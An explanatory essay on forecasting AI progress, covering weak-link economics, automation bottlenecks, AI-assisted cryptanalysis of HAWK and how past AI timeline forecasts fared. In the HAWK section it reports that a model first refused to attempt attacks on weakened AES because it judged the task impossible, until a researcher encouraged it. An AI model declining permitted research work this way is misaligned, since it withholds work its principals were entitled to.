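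Errors create bottlenecks too. If a job requires ten independent steps to succeed, and each is 95% reliable, the whole job succeeds only about 60% of the time. If nine steps are 99% reliable and the tenth only 50%, the job succeeds about 46% of the time. Making the nine strong steps perfect would raise that to just 50%, while bringing the weak step up to 99% would raise it to about 90%.

Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers behind the experiment with consultants, describes a real bottleneck in *The Shape of AI* (One Useful Thing, December 2025). In two days, researchers used GPT-4.1 to reproduce and update 12 Cochrane reviews, which combine the studies on a medical question. This would normally take about 12 work-years. The model was more accurate than human reviewers, but it couldn't open supplementary files or email authors for unpublished data. These gaps caused less than 1% of the errors,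 yet a person still had to deal with them.

If that person had to do only 1% of the original work, it would take them about six weeks. A reviewer would still be needed, but each one could complete 100 times as many reviews. Unless demand for reviews also grew enormously, most reviewers would have to find other work. The weakest skill therefore determines whether a job disappears entirely, but it doesn't reliably predict how many people will still have that job.

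Forecasts of full automation also depend heavily on the question asked. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) discusses a large 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labor. The second question also involves whether employers use the machines, which may explain some of the 69-year gap. Framing the same question differently moved answers by 10 to 15 years. Forecasts have since shifted to much earlier dates.

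### How economists model weak links

For small improvements, a weighted average works well. If AI cuts the cost of some tasks by 30%, and those tasks account for 20% of all costs, the economy saves about 6%. Economists disagree about the inputs to such calculations. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that Daron Acemoglu estimated AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimated 0.7 points.

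For large improvements, the result depends on how easily one task can replace another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is zero, tasks have to come in fixed proportions, like car bodies and wheels, and the scarcest one limits the total. When σ is infinite, more of one task can fully make up for less of another, so the total is a weighted sum. Models of weak links put σ between zero and one.

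Michael Kremer's O-ring theory, from 1993, is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. It makes output proportional to

*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ

where each *q* is the quality of one step, from 0 to 1. Nobody can do a step better than perfectly, so excellent work on nine steps can't make up for failure on the tenth. Extra workers can't replace quality either. The theory also implies that fixing a weak step is worth more when the other steps are good. If nine steps each succeed half the time, raising the tenth from 50% to 100% adds only 0.1 percentage points to the overall success rate. If the nine succeed 99% of the time, the same improvement adds 46 points.

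Cost disease, an idea from the economist William Baumol, describes how weak links affect prices. A string quartet needs as many musicians as it did two centuries ago, but their pay has to keep up with pay in industries where productivity has grown, so concerts become relatively expensive. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this idea to AI in 2019, using a model with an elasticity of substitution (σ) below one.

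Suppose an economy needs equal amounts of two tasks, and each costs $50. If AI cuts the cost of the first by 90%, the total falls from $100 to $55. Another 90% cut lowers it only to $50.50. The first task now accounts for about 1% of spending, so further progress on it hardly matters. Aghion and his co-authors still thought explosive growth was possible if AI fully automated both the production of goods and the discovery of ideas.

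Jones and Tonetti go further by letting new ideas drive automation. Within each task, machines and workers are perfect substitutes, so firms use whichever is cheaper. Across tasks, σ is below one:

*Y* = (Σ *Y*ᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

*Y* is total output and *Y*ᵢ is the amount of task *i*. With unlimited amounts of every task except one, output would equal the amount of that task. Abundance in a small part of the economy adds little to output. Software is about 2% of the US economy, so if σ is 0.5 and nothing else changes, an infinite supply of software would make the country only about 2% richer.

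In this model, automating a task brings no immediate gain, because a firm switches to a machine when it costs the same as the worker. The gain comes afterward, because machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if US businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, they would have lost 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023. To estimate which tasks firms had automated, they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a step they call "heroic".

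In their simulations of the future, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, incomes explode, but not until around 2060, because the last weak links have to be automated first. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) objects that automation will come sooner, and expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in their fastest scenario. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the disagreement between economists and people in the AI industry to weak links.

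Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a model that links investment in computing to the share of tasks AI can do, and then to economic output. It also keeps σ below one, but users can choose whether workers who lose a task to AI can move to the tasks that remain. Suppose AI takes over 80% of tasks and can do unlimited amounts of them. GATE's formula then gives these limits on the total work done, relative to the amount before AI:

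| Elasticity (σ) | Workers can't change tasks | Workers move freely |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1 time | 5 times |
| 0.25 | 1.7 times | 8.5 times |
| 0.5 | 5 times | 25 times |
| 0.8 | 625 times | 3,125 times |

The fivefold limit on a single job (the top right figure) applies when the job needs its tasks in fixed proportions and the worker can spend all day on the remaining tasks. The limit is far higher if people can switch to using more of what AI makes cheap. Output would rise more slowly than these figures at first, because production also requires buildings, machines and land.

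Changing σ from 0.5 to 0.8 raises the limit 125-fold, and nobody knows what σ would be in an economy where AI does most of the work. Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5, but that measures substitution between capital and labor as a whole, not between individual tasks. The models give good reason to think that partial automation brings less growth than the share of automated tasks suggests, but their dates for a growth explosion are much less reliable.

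### Why a bottleneck may not last

People can sometimes cover an AI's gaps. If a professional takes over the two skills where System B scores below 100, the pair's lowest score is 100, and the pair keeps System B's 250 on its best skill. But the professional has to know where the gaps are, and the consultants using GPT-4 often didn't.

Firms can also reorganize work around what AI does well. In Jones and Tonetti's farming example, people once tilled soil by hand, then with an ox and plow, and now with a GPS-guided tractor. Farmers didn't need a machine that could use a hoe like a person. Mollick describes a similar change in how AI makes slides. AI companies had their models write code to build each slide, which worked but gave rather dull results. When Google's image generator became good enough, the company's NotebookLM app could draw each slide as a single picture.

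The same example supports Mollick's main point, that fixing one weakness can make many uses possible at once. Models could already summarize a book and choose a suitable style for a presentation, but those skills were of little use for slides while the images were poor. Mollick borrows the term "reverse salient" from Thomas Hughes, a historian of electrical systems, for a single technical or social problem that holds back a whole system. By Kremer's arithmetic, developers gain more from fixing such a problem as the model gets better at everything else, which gives them a reason to concentrate on it.

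Some bottlenecks are outside a developer's control. AI may find promising drugs ten times faster, but researchers still have to recruit patients for clinical trials and wait for the results. An agent with an email account could now write to the researchers behind a medical study, but it would still have to wait for a reply. Fixing one bottleneck also exposes the next. If all of a job has been automated except two tasks that took 15% and 5% of the time, output can rise at most fivefold. Automating the larger task raises that limit to twentyfold, and the smaller task becomes the bottleneck.

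Mollick also discusses a popular drawing by the writer Tomas Pueyo, in which AI's abilities keep growing while human ability stays fixed, so even AI's weakest skills eventually pass human level. If the weakest necessary skill reaches that level only a few years after the others, full automation is delayed by only those few years. Mollick is less sure this will happen, because models can't permanently learn from new tasks and that may be hard to fix.

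### The HAWK attack

A person who wants to cause harm can choose a method that suits the AI's best skill, whereas an employer needs whatever skills the job requires. The clearest recent example of what one very strong skill can do comes from defensive research on HAWK, a candidate for a US digital signature standard. Digital signatures let a browser check that it has reached the real website. HAWK was designed to resist attacks by quantum computers and had survived two years of expert review.

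In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that the Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halved HAWK's key strength. The work took about 60 hours and $100,000 of model use. The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but wasn't an expert in this kind of cryptography, and mostly helped with project management.

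Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the attack put no users at risk, and the larger versions remain impractical to break. Wetmore (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* that the HAWK team withdrew the scheme, and considers this a success for the review process. An attacker who found a similar flaw in a widely used scheme could have done serious harm.

The model's weaknesses didn't prevent any of this. In a related project, Anthropic asked it to improve attacks on a weakened version of AES, one of the most widely used ciphers. At first it wouldn't try, because it considered the task impossible. A researcher got it to continue with a few encouraging messages and no technical help. A forecast based on the model's weakest skill, or even its average skill, would have missed what it could do with that support.

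An attacker can also fail often and still succeed, while a defender has to stop every attempt. With 300 independent attempts that each have a 1% chance of success, at least one will succeed 95% of the time. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links may bring the risks of AI forward even as they delay the benefits, because breaking one link can disable a whole chain. For example, someone could use an AI that is superhuman at software to hack the financial system long before AI could run a bank.

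But many kinds of harm require several skills. An attack that needs laboratory work, money and reliable accomplices is again limited by the necessary skill that the attacker and the AI together are weakest in.

### Bottlenecks in AI research

AI research matters more than most jobs here because faster research would bring every other AI ability sooner. It also has many connected steps, and a failure at any of them can hold up the rest. OpenAI lists designing an improvement, writing tests for it, building the software to try it at scale, catching bugs and adding it to a main training run. OpenAI expects the hardest tasks to automate to take up more of its researchers' time, and computing power may become a tighter limit as other bottlenecks ease. OpenAI's agents have become much more active, but in August they still did very little high-level planning.

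O'Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, argues that faster coding mostly shifts the bottleneck to computing power and checking. He contrasts informal reports from Anthropic's staff that their productivity rose twelvefold with METR's estimate that progress has roughly doubled. Both could be right if AI made 55% of the work twelve times faster and left the rest unchanged, since research as a whole would then go about twice as fast. Even if that 55% took no time at all, research would go only 2.2 times as fast. Alternatively, the staff may have overestimated how much AI helps them.

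Checking is already a bottleneck in some research. Anthropic's model took a week to find the improved attack on weakened AES, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident it was right. If the model had found it instantly, the project would have taken about four weeks instead of five. The HAWK attack was much easier to verify because the researchers could run it to see whether it worked. OpenAI had a similar problem with mathematical results it released on October 6, 2026. The Rundown AI reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and its consequences, and revised 14 others. Computer-checked proofs avoid most of this work, but most claims in research on AI models have no equivalent check.

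There is also evidence that AI can relieve bottlenecks. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours to help researchers with failed experiments. Attendance fell in 2026 as coding agents took over much of the troubleshooting, and one team ended its office hours.

Computing power may also be easier to redirect than a fixed-proportions model implies. In August, security restrictions cut the computing power that OpenAI used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models by 59% in a week. Increased use by other models offset about 85% of the drop. OpenAI measured the computing power used, not what the researchers learned, so these figures don't show whether the substitute experiments were as useful.

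How much AI can speed up research depends heavily on whether it can also reduce the need for computing power. Suppose researchers spend 20% of a project's time waiting for experiments to run. If AI made everything else instantaneous, research would go five times as fast. If AI also designed experiments that gave the same answers with half the computation, and this halved the waiting time, research would go ten times as fast.

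## How should a forecast be built when abilities are uneven and a limit is possible?

A forecaster has to choose an outcome before combining numbers for different abilities, because some outcomes depend on the weakest ability and others on the strongest. Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) often skip this step. Sarma and colleagues list eight definitions of AGI in use and describe it as "a family of related concepts".

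### What the date refers to

An uneven AI system may meet one of those definitions years before another, whereas one that improved evenly would meet most of them at about the same time. One could therefore object that "when will AGI arrive?" isn't a question about a single quantity.

This objection works against vague definitions but not against strict ones. If AGI means AI that matches experts at every cognitive task, it arrives when AI reaches that level on the last task. That date is well defined however uneven the other abilities are. But one obscure task could delay that date until years after AI had transformed the economy. Changing "every" to "virtually every" avoids this, but then someone has to decide which tasks to leave out.

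Forecasters also have to specify which stage of progress they are predicting. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when widespread products use it, and when it measurably affects society. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. US manufacturing took two to four decades to get its productivity gains from electricity, though ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months.

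Several groups have published dates for different targets. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. RAND (2025) reviewed trends and earlier forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events). The most recent dates are in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), a post by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

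| What has to happen | Who forecast it, and when | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided machines outperform humans at every possible task | AI researchers, 2023 | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 |
| All occupations become fully automatable | The same researchers, 2023 | 50% by 2116 |
| AI matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work | RAND, 2025 | Plausibly 2030 to 2040, or earlier |
| A commercial system beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of such tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labor | Expert panel, spring 2026 | Median 2050, if it happens this century |
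| An AI company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers without AI | AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| AI beats top human experts at virtually all tasks | AI Futures Project, November 2026 | 35–65% before 2028 |

The 2023 survey's 69-year gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations is hard to justify. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that outperformed people at every task could presumably do every occupation too. Sarma and colleagues read the occupation question as including economic deployment. But AI Impacts, which ran the survey, told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption" when answering the task question, and its later analysis, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, treats both questions as being about feasibility. The analysis pools the answers and gets a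 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This 55-year range describes the researchers' views much better than the single year 2047.

The expert panel's median date of 2050 is also easy to misread, because it assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert gave that an 80% chance. The overall chance reaches 50% when the chance given arrival reaches 62.5%, since 62.5% of 80% is 50%. Given arrival, the panel put the chance at 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so the unconditional median is roughly 2057.

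The panelists were predicting when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after it does. The institute had already revised its announcement of the panel, *Introducing LEAP*, after readers found an error involving this kind of framing.

The AI Futures Project's dates are much earlier than the panel's, and most of the gap must come from different expectations about progress. Definitions can't explain a gap this large. The AI Futures Project is forecasting when AI will beat top experts at virtually everything, which is harder than beating the 90th percentile, yet its date is decades earlier. The panel's requirements on price and commercial availability might account for a few years. Some of the gap must also come from timing, because the panel answered in April and May, before METR published its assessment of Anthropic.

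Lifland and colleagues used several methods to forecast the arrival of AI that replaces researchers. Simple extrapolations of research ability, automation levels and staff-reported productivity gains gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Their more detailed model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate, gave February 2027. These methods agree fairly well, but nearly all of them depend on METR's estimate or on figures from Anthropic and its staff, so an error there would move most of the dates together.

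### A worked example

A forecast that anyone can score needs a concrete outcome. However, Sarma and colleagues point out that the narrow, verifiable criteria on forecasting platforms tend to describe something easier than AGI, which probably makes those platforms' dates too early. Even so, a narrow question with a clear answer is usually more useful than a broad question without one.

A forecaster might ask whether, by December 2028, an AI agent on general sale will complete half of a random sample of custom software projects for small firms, without human help and to the clients' satisfaction. Suppose each project has three parts. The agent has to work out what the client wants, do coding that would take a professional 40 hours, and operate the client's existing programs through their screens, which would take a professional an hour. If it succeeds at each part 80% of the time, and its failures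 are independent, it completes 51% of the projects.

A forecast for coding can start from METR's trend, which implies a 50% time horizon of about 43 hours in November 2026. The comparison with OpenAI's internal data suggested that horizons on real work are about 15 times shorter, which reduces the estimate to 2.9 hours. Succeeding at 40-hour tasks 80% of the time requires a 50% horizon about five times as long, or 200 hours. Getting from 2.9 to 200 hours takes just over six doublings. At four months per doubling, which is between METR's 3.6 months and the five months calculated from OpenAI's data, that would take about two years.

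For operating programs by screen, the horizon was about two minutes in early 2025. Five doublings since then would make it about an hour, or four minutes after the same 15-fold discount. An hour of screen work at 80% reliability needs a horizon of about five hours, which is again just over six doublings from the discounted figure, or two years away. The discount comes from AI research at one company, so applying it to office programs is a guess. Progress on simple computer tasks has been fast, with the best score on the OSWorld test rising from 24.5% to 72.6% over about a year, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

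Nobody has measured a comparable level or growth rate for AI's ability to work out what a client wants. If that ability also needs six doublings but each takes a year, the trend puts it six years away.

| Ability | Time to the required level, on trend | Chance by December 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 2 years | 50% |
| Operating programs by screen | 2 years | 50% |
| Working out what the client wants | 6 years (assumed) | 20% |

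The chances in the last column are judgments. A target that the central trend reaches in two years gets 50%, because growth could turn out faster or slower. The third ability gets 20% because, with no measurements, it could arrive much sooner than six years from now.

The growth rate matters more here than the discount. Raising the discount from 15 to 30 adds one doubling, or four months. Lengthening the doubling time from four months to five adds six months for each of the first two abilities.

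All three abilities have to reach the required level. If they were independent, the chance of that would be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 5%. If they were so closely linked that the other two had always arrived by the time the hardest one did, it would be 20%. The actual chance is somewhere between, because the same computers, training methods and AI research assistants would speed up all three.

A simple way to allow for this is to imagine a fast world and a slow world, each with a 50% chance. The three abilities have chances of 80%, 80% and 30% in the fast world and 20%, 20% and 10% in the slow one, which average to the figures in the table. The chance of getting all three is 19.2% in the fast world and 0.4% in the slow one, so the forecast is about 10%, about twice the result of multiplying the averages.

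The same calculation shows which ability the forecaster should study further. If the forecaster knew for certain that coding would be good enough by 2028, the forecast would rise only from 10% to 13%, whereas knowing the same about understanding clients would raise it to 34%.

Measuring something close to the outcome also helps. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) no longer wanted to rely on time horizons alone to predict full automation of coding, because it was unclear what horizon would correspond to it, or whether any finite one would. They now prefer to use uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. They extrapolate uplift minus one, since an uplift of 1 means AI gives no help. For example, if engineers work twice as fast with AI, uplift minus one is 1, and it must grow to 9 for a tenfold uplift.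 If it doubles every six months, that takes 3.2 doublings, or about 19 months.

### Why an S-curve hides its top

So far the example assumes that growth continues. An ability approaching a ceiling might instead follow an S-curve, which starts out looking exponential and then levels off:

*y* = *x* / (1 + *x*/*K*)

Here *x* is the level exponential growth would give, *K* is the upper limit and *y* is the actual level. On the S-curve, *y*/*x* = 1 − *y*/*K*, so the percentage by which an ability falls below the exponential equals the percentage of its limit already reached. An ability at 1% of its limit is 1% below the exponential, and one at 10% is 10% below. Measured horizons can easily be wrong by a factor of two, and the S-curve doesn't fall to half the exponential until the ability is halfway to its limit.

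By then there is little warning left, because going from 10% of the top to 50% takes 3.2 of the original doubling times, or 11 months at METR's latest rate. Before that, small differences give very different values of *K*, as METR found with its own data.

Understanding the mechanism behind a trend can reveal a limit that is not yet visible in the data. Passenger aircraft got much faster between 1930 and 1960, then leveled off at about 500 knots. Extrapolating from the speed records of the 1940s would have missed this, but an engineer who understood how sharply drag rises near the speed of sound could have predicted it. Nobody has found an equally clear barrier for current AI methods.

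### Mixing growth with a possible stop

A forecaster who can't locate a ceiling can still allow for one. Suppose that each year there is a probability *h* that growth stops for good. A target that is *T* years away on trend is then reached with probability

(1 − *h*)^*T*

With a 15% yearly chance of a stop, a target two years away has a 72% chance, and one six years away has 38%.

| Yearly chance that growth stops | Target 2 years away | Target 6 years away |
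|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 74% |
| 15% | 72% | 38% |
| 30% | 49% | 12% |

A limit is more likely to affect abilities that improve slowly, because their growth has to continue for longer. In the software example, a 15% yearly chance that all progress stops lowers the forecast from 10% to about 7%. If each of the three abilities had an independent 15% yearly chance of stopping, the forecast would fall to about 4%.

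The 15% yearly risk does not come from any data set, but Lindy's Law, which Scott Alexander applied to new paradigms, offers a rough check. METR's exponential trend has lasted about seven years, so under this rule it has a one in eight chance of ending in the next year. The yearly risk falls as the trend gets older, so the chance of it surviving six more years is 7/13, or 54%, compared with 38% if the risk stayed at 15%.

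How likely slow abilities are to be cut short also depends on what stops progress. A shortage of money or chips would stop it at a certain date, when slow abilities would have improved less, whereas a ceiling in the method would stop it at a certain level of ability, however long that took to reach. If each doubling carries a 5% chance of hitting such a ceiling, coding and understanding clients, both six doublings away, have the same 74% chance of reaching their targets.

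Growth might also slow without stopping. If it dropped to half speed today, a target two years away would take four years, and one six years away would take twelve. A fuller forecast would include separate probabilities for growth at the current pace, slower growth, a stop and an acceleration.

### Four paths without probabilities

Scenario planners describe similar branches but often leave out the probabilities. OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, from an organization of mostly wealthy countries, sets out four. Its writers, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), used information up to October 2025 and interviewed experts, who had little confidence in their own ability to predict the pace of progress. They considered all four paths plausible:

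| Path | AI systems in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Progress stalls | About the same as in 2025, doing tasks that take people hours, with a lot of human support |
| Progress slows | Do well-defined tasks that take people hours or days |
| Progress continues | Do many month-long professional tasks on a computer, but learn poorly on the job |
| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive tasks, though robots still mostly lag |

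Each path gets a score from 1 to 5 on each of nine abilities, where 5 is about human level. In late 2024, AI scored 3 on language, creativity, vision, and the combined category of knowledge, learning and memory. It scored 2 on social interaction, problem solving, critical thinking, physical manipulation, and robotic intelligence. The main paths assume that the abilities keep improving at their current relative rates. Each path also has two variants with a different mix of scores. In "AI as a Narrow Tool", a variant of the stalled path, problem solving rises to 3 and the other scores don't change. Other variants are called "Forgetful AI" and "Digital-Only AI".

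The lowest path was already out of date for software in February 2026, the month it was published. Hobbs and colleagues illustrated this stall by doubling the task lengths that AI could handle in 2025, which gave four hours for software in 2030. That same month, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could handle 12-hour software tasks. On METR's trend, AI might be able to handle month-long software tasks, which belong to the third path, by mid-2027, at least when the instructions are clear.

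The stalled path also allows three minutes for controlling a simulated robot arm, and progress on software doesn't rule that out. Different abilities can follow different paths, so a planner should probably choose a path for each ability instead of one for AI as a whole. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* groups its five scenarios by whether progress slows, continues or takes off, with no separate group for a stall.

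These scenarios have no probabilities, so nobody can score them or use them alone to decide how much to spend on preparing for each. They are more useful for checking whether a plan would work in several futures. Sarma and colleagues suggest adding triggers for a new assessment, such as AI completing multi-week software projects on its own or automating more than half of AI research.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

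In January 2026, the best model had a 50% time horizon of about five hours on METR's software tasks. Cotra's median forecast for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th of about 40. Seven weeks later, after the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6, she wrote that her forecast was much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours. The 43 hours implied by METR's November trend is slightly above her original 80th percentile and less than half her revised guess. METR had changed its tasks by then, so the comparison is rough, but her January forecast seems to have been too low and her March guess too high.

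Greenblatt had made the opposite mistake a year earlier. He saw reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5's horizon was just over two hours. Opus 4.6 reached eight hours about six months later.

Epoch AI's review covers 421 people who forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025 about a year ahead. The AI Digest ran the survey and recruited most of them through its X posts and monthly newsletter. Half of the respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

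| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

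People who expected human-level AI before 2030 were no better at predicting the next year's benchmark results than people who expected it later. A good record on such predictions is therefore weak evidence that someone's long-range forecast is right.

Forecasts for 2026 were further off. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares several groups' predictions with the results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months.

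The largest errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an open problem of Millennium Prize stature was about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and an AI-assisted proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, followed in November. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027. He had also predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but the score was 94% by September.

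He traces part of his error to assuming that percentages rise in a straight line. Early on an S-curve, going from 2% to 4% is about as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, because each roughly doubles the odds of success. Scores on FrontierMath rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% nine months later. That multiplied the odds by about 23, which is four and a half doublings, or one every two months.

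The Forecasting Research Institute's panel also underestimated the pace of progress on software. In spring 2026, the median expert expected AI to reach 80% success on eight-hour tasks by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it by 2028. With METR's usual slope, a 50% horizon of 43 hours implies an 80% horizon of almost nine hours, so AI has probably already reached 80% success on eight-hour tasks.

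Forecasts of a plateau have done badly in the same fields. One commentator expected METR's trend to slow, but it has not clearly done so. When the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt made an aggressive prediction about AI and mathematics in July 2025, Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Dwarkesh Patel, who had stressed that models can't learn on the job, now expects superintelligence by 2030.

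Cautious forecasters did better on the wider economy. Todd notes that he and most others expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there have been none. Revenue, however, grew faster than superforecasters expected. They predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would reach $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

The best-known aggressive forecast is *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of a very rapid takeoff. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. At 75%, an event two years into the scenario would take two years and eight months. But the scenario underestimated revenue, and by November the group estimated that AI was speeding up AI research as much as the scenario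 had predicted for five months later. Even the most aggressive version of the group's model had put the chance of such a speed-up below 4%.

The group has also moved its dates earlier several times. Between January and April, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AI that replaces human software engineers went from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, he gave a 50% chance that AI would replace researchers before 2029, and by November he thought 2027 likely. Forecasters who can guess which way their next revision will go should make that revision now. But a few revisions in the same direction can happen by chance, and early 2026 brought several surprises that pointed to earlier dates.

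Many of the misses share a cause. In early 2025, nobody knew whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, and Todd says he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. The new trend continued, so forecasts about mathematics, coding and revenue were all too low. These misses are closer to one mistake than to a dozen independent ones, so they are weaker evidence that the next round of forecasts will also underestimate progress. Nearly all of the scored questions also concern benchmarks or money, so forecasters have hardly any record on abilities that are hard to score.
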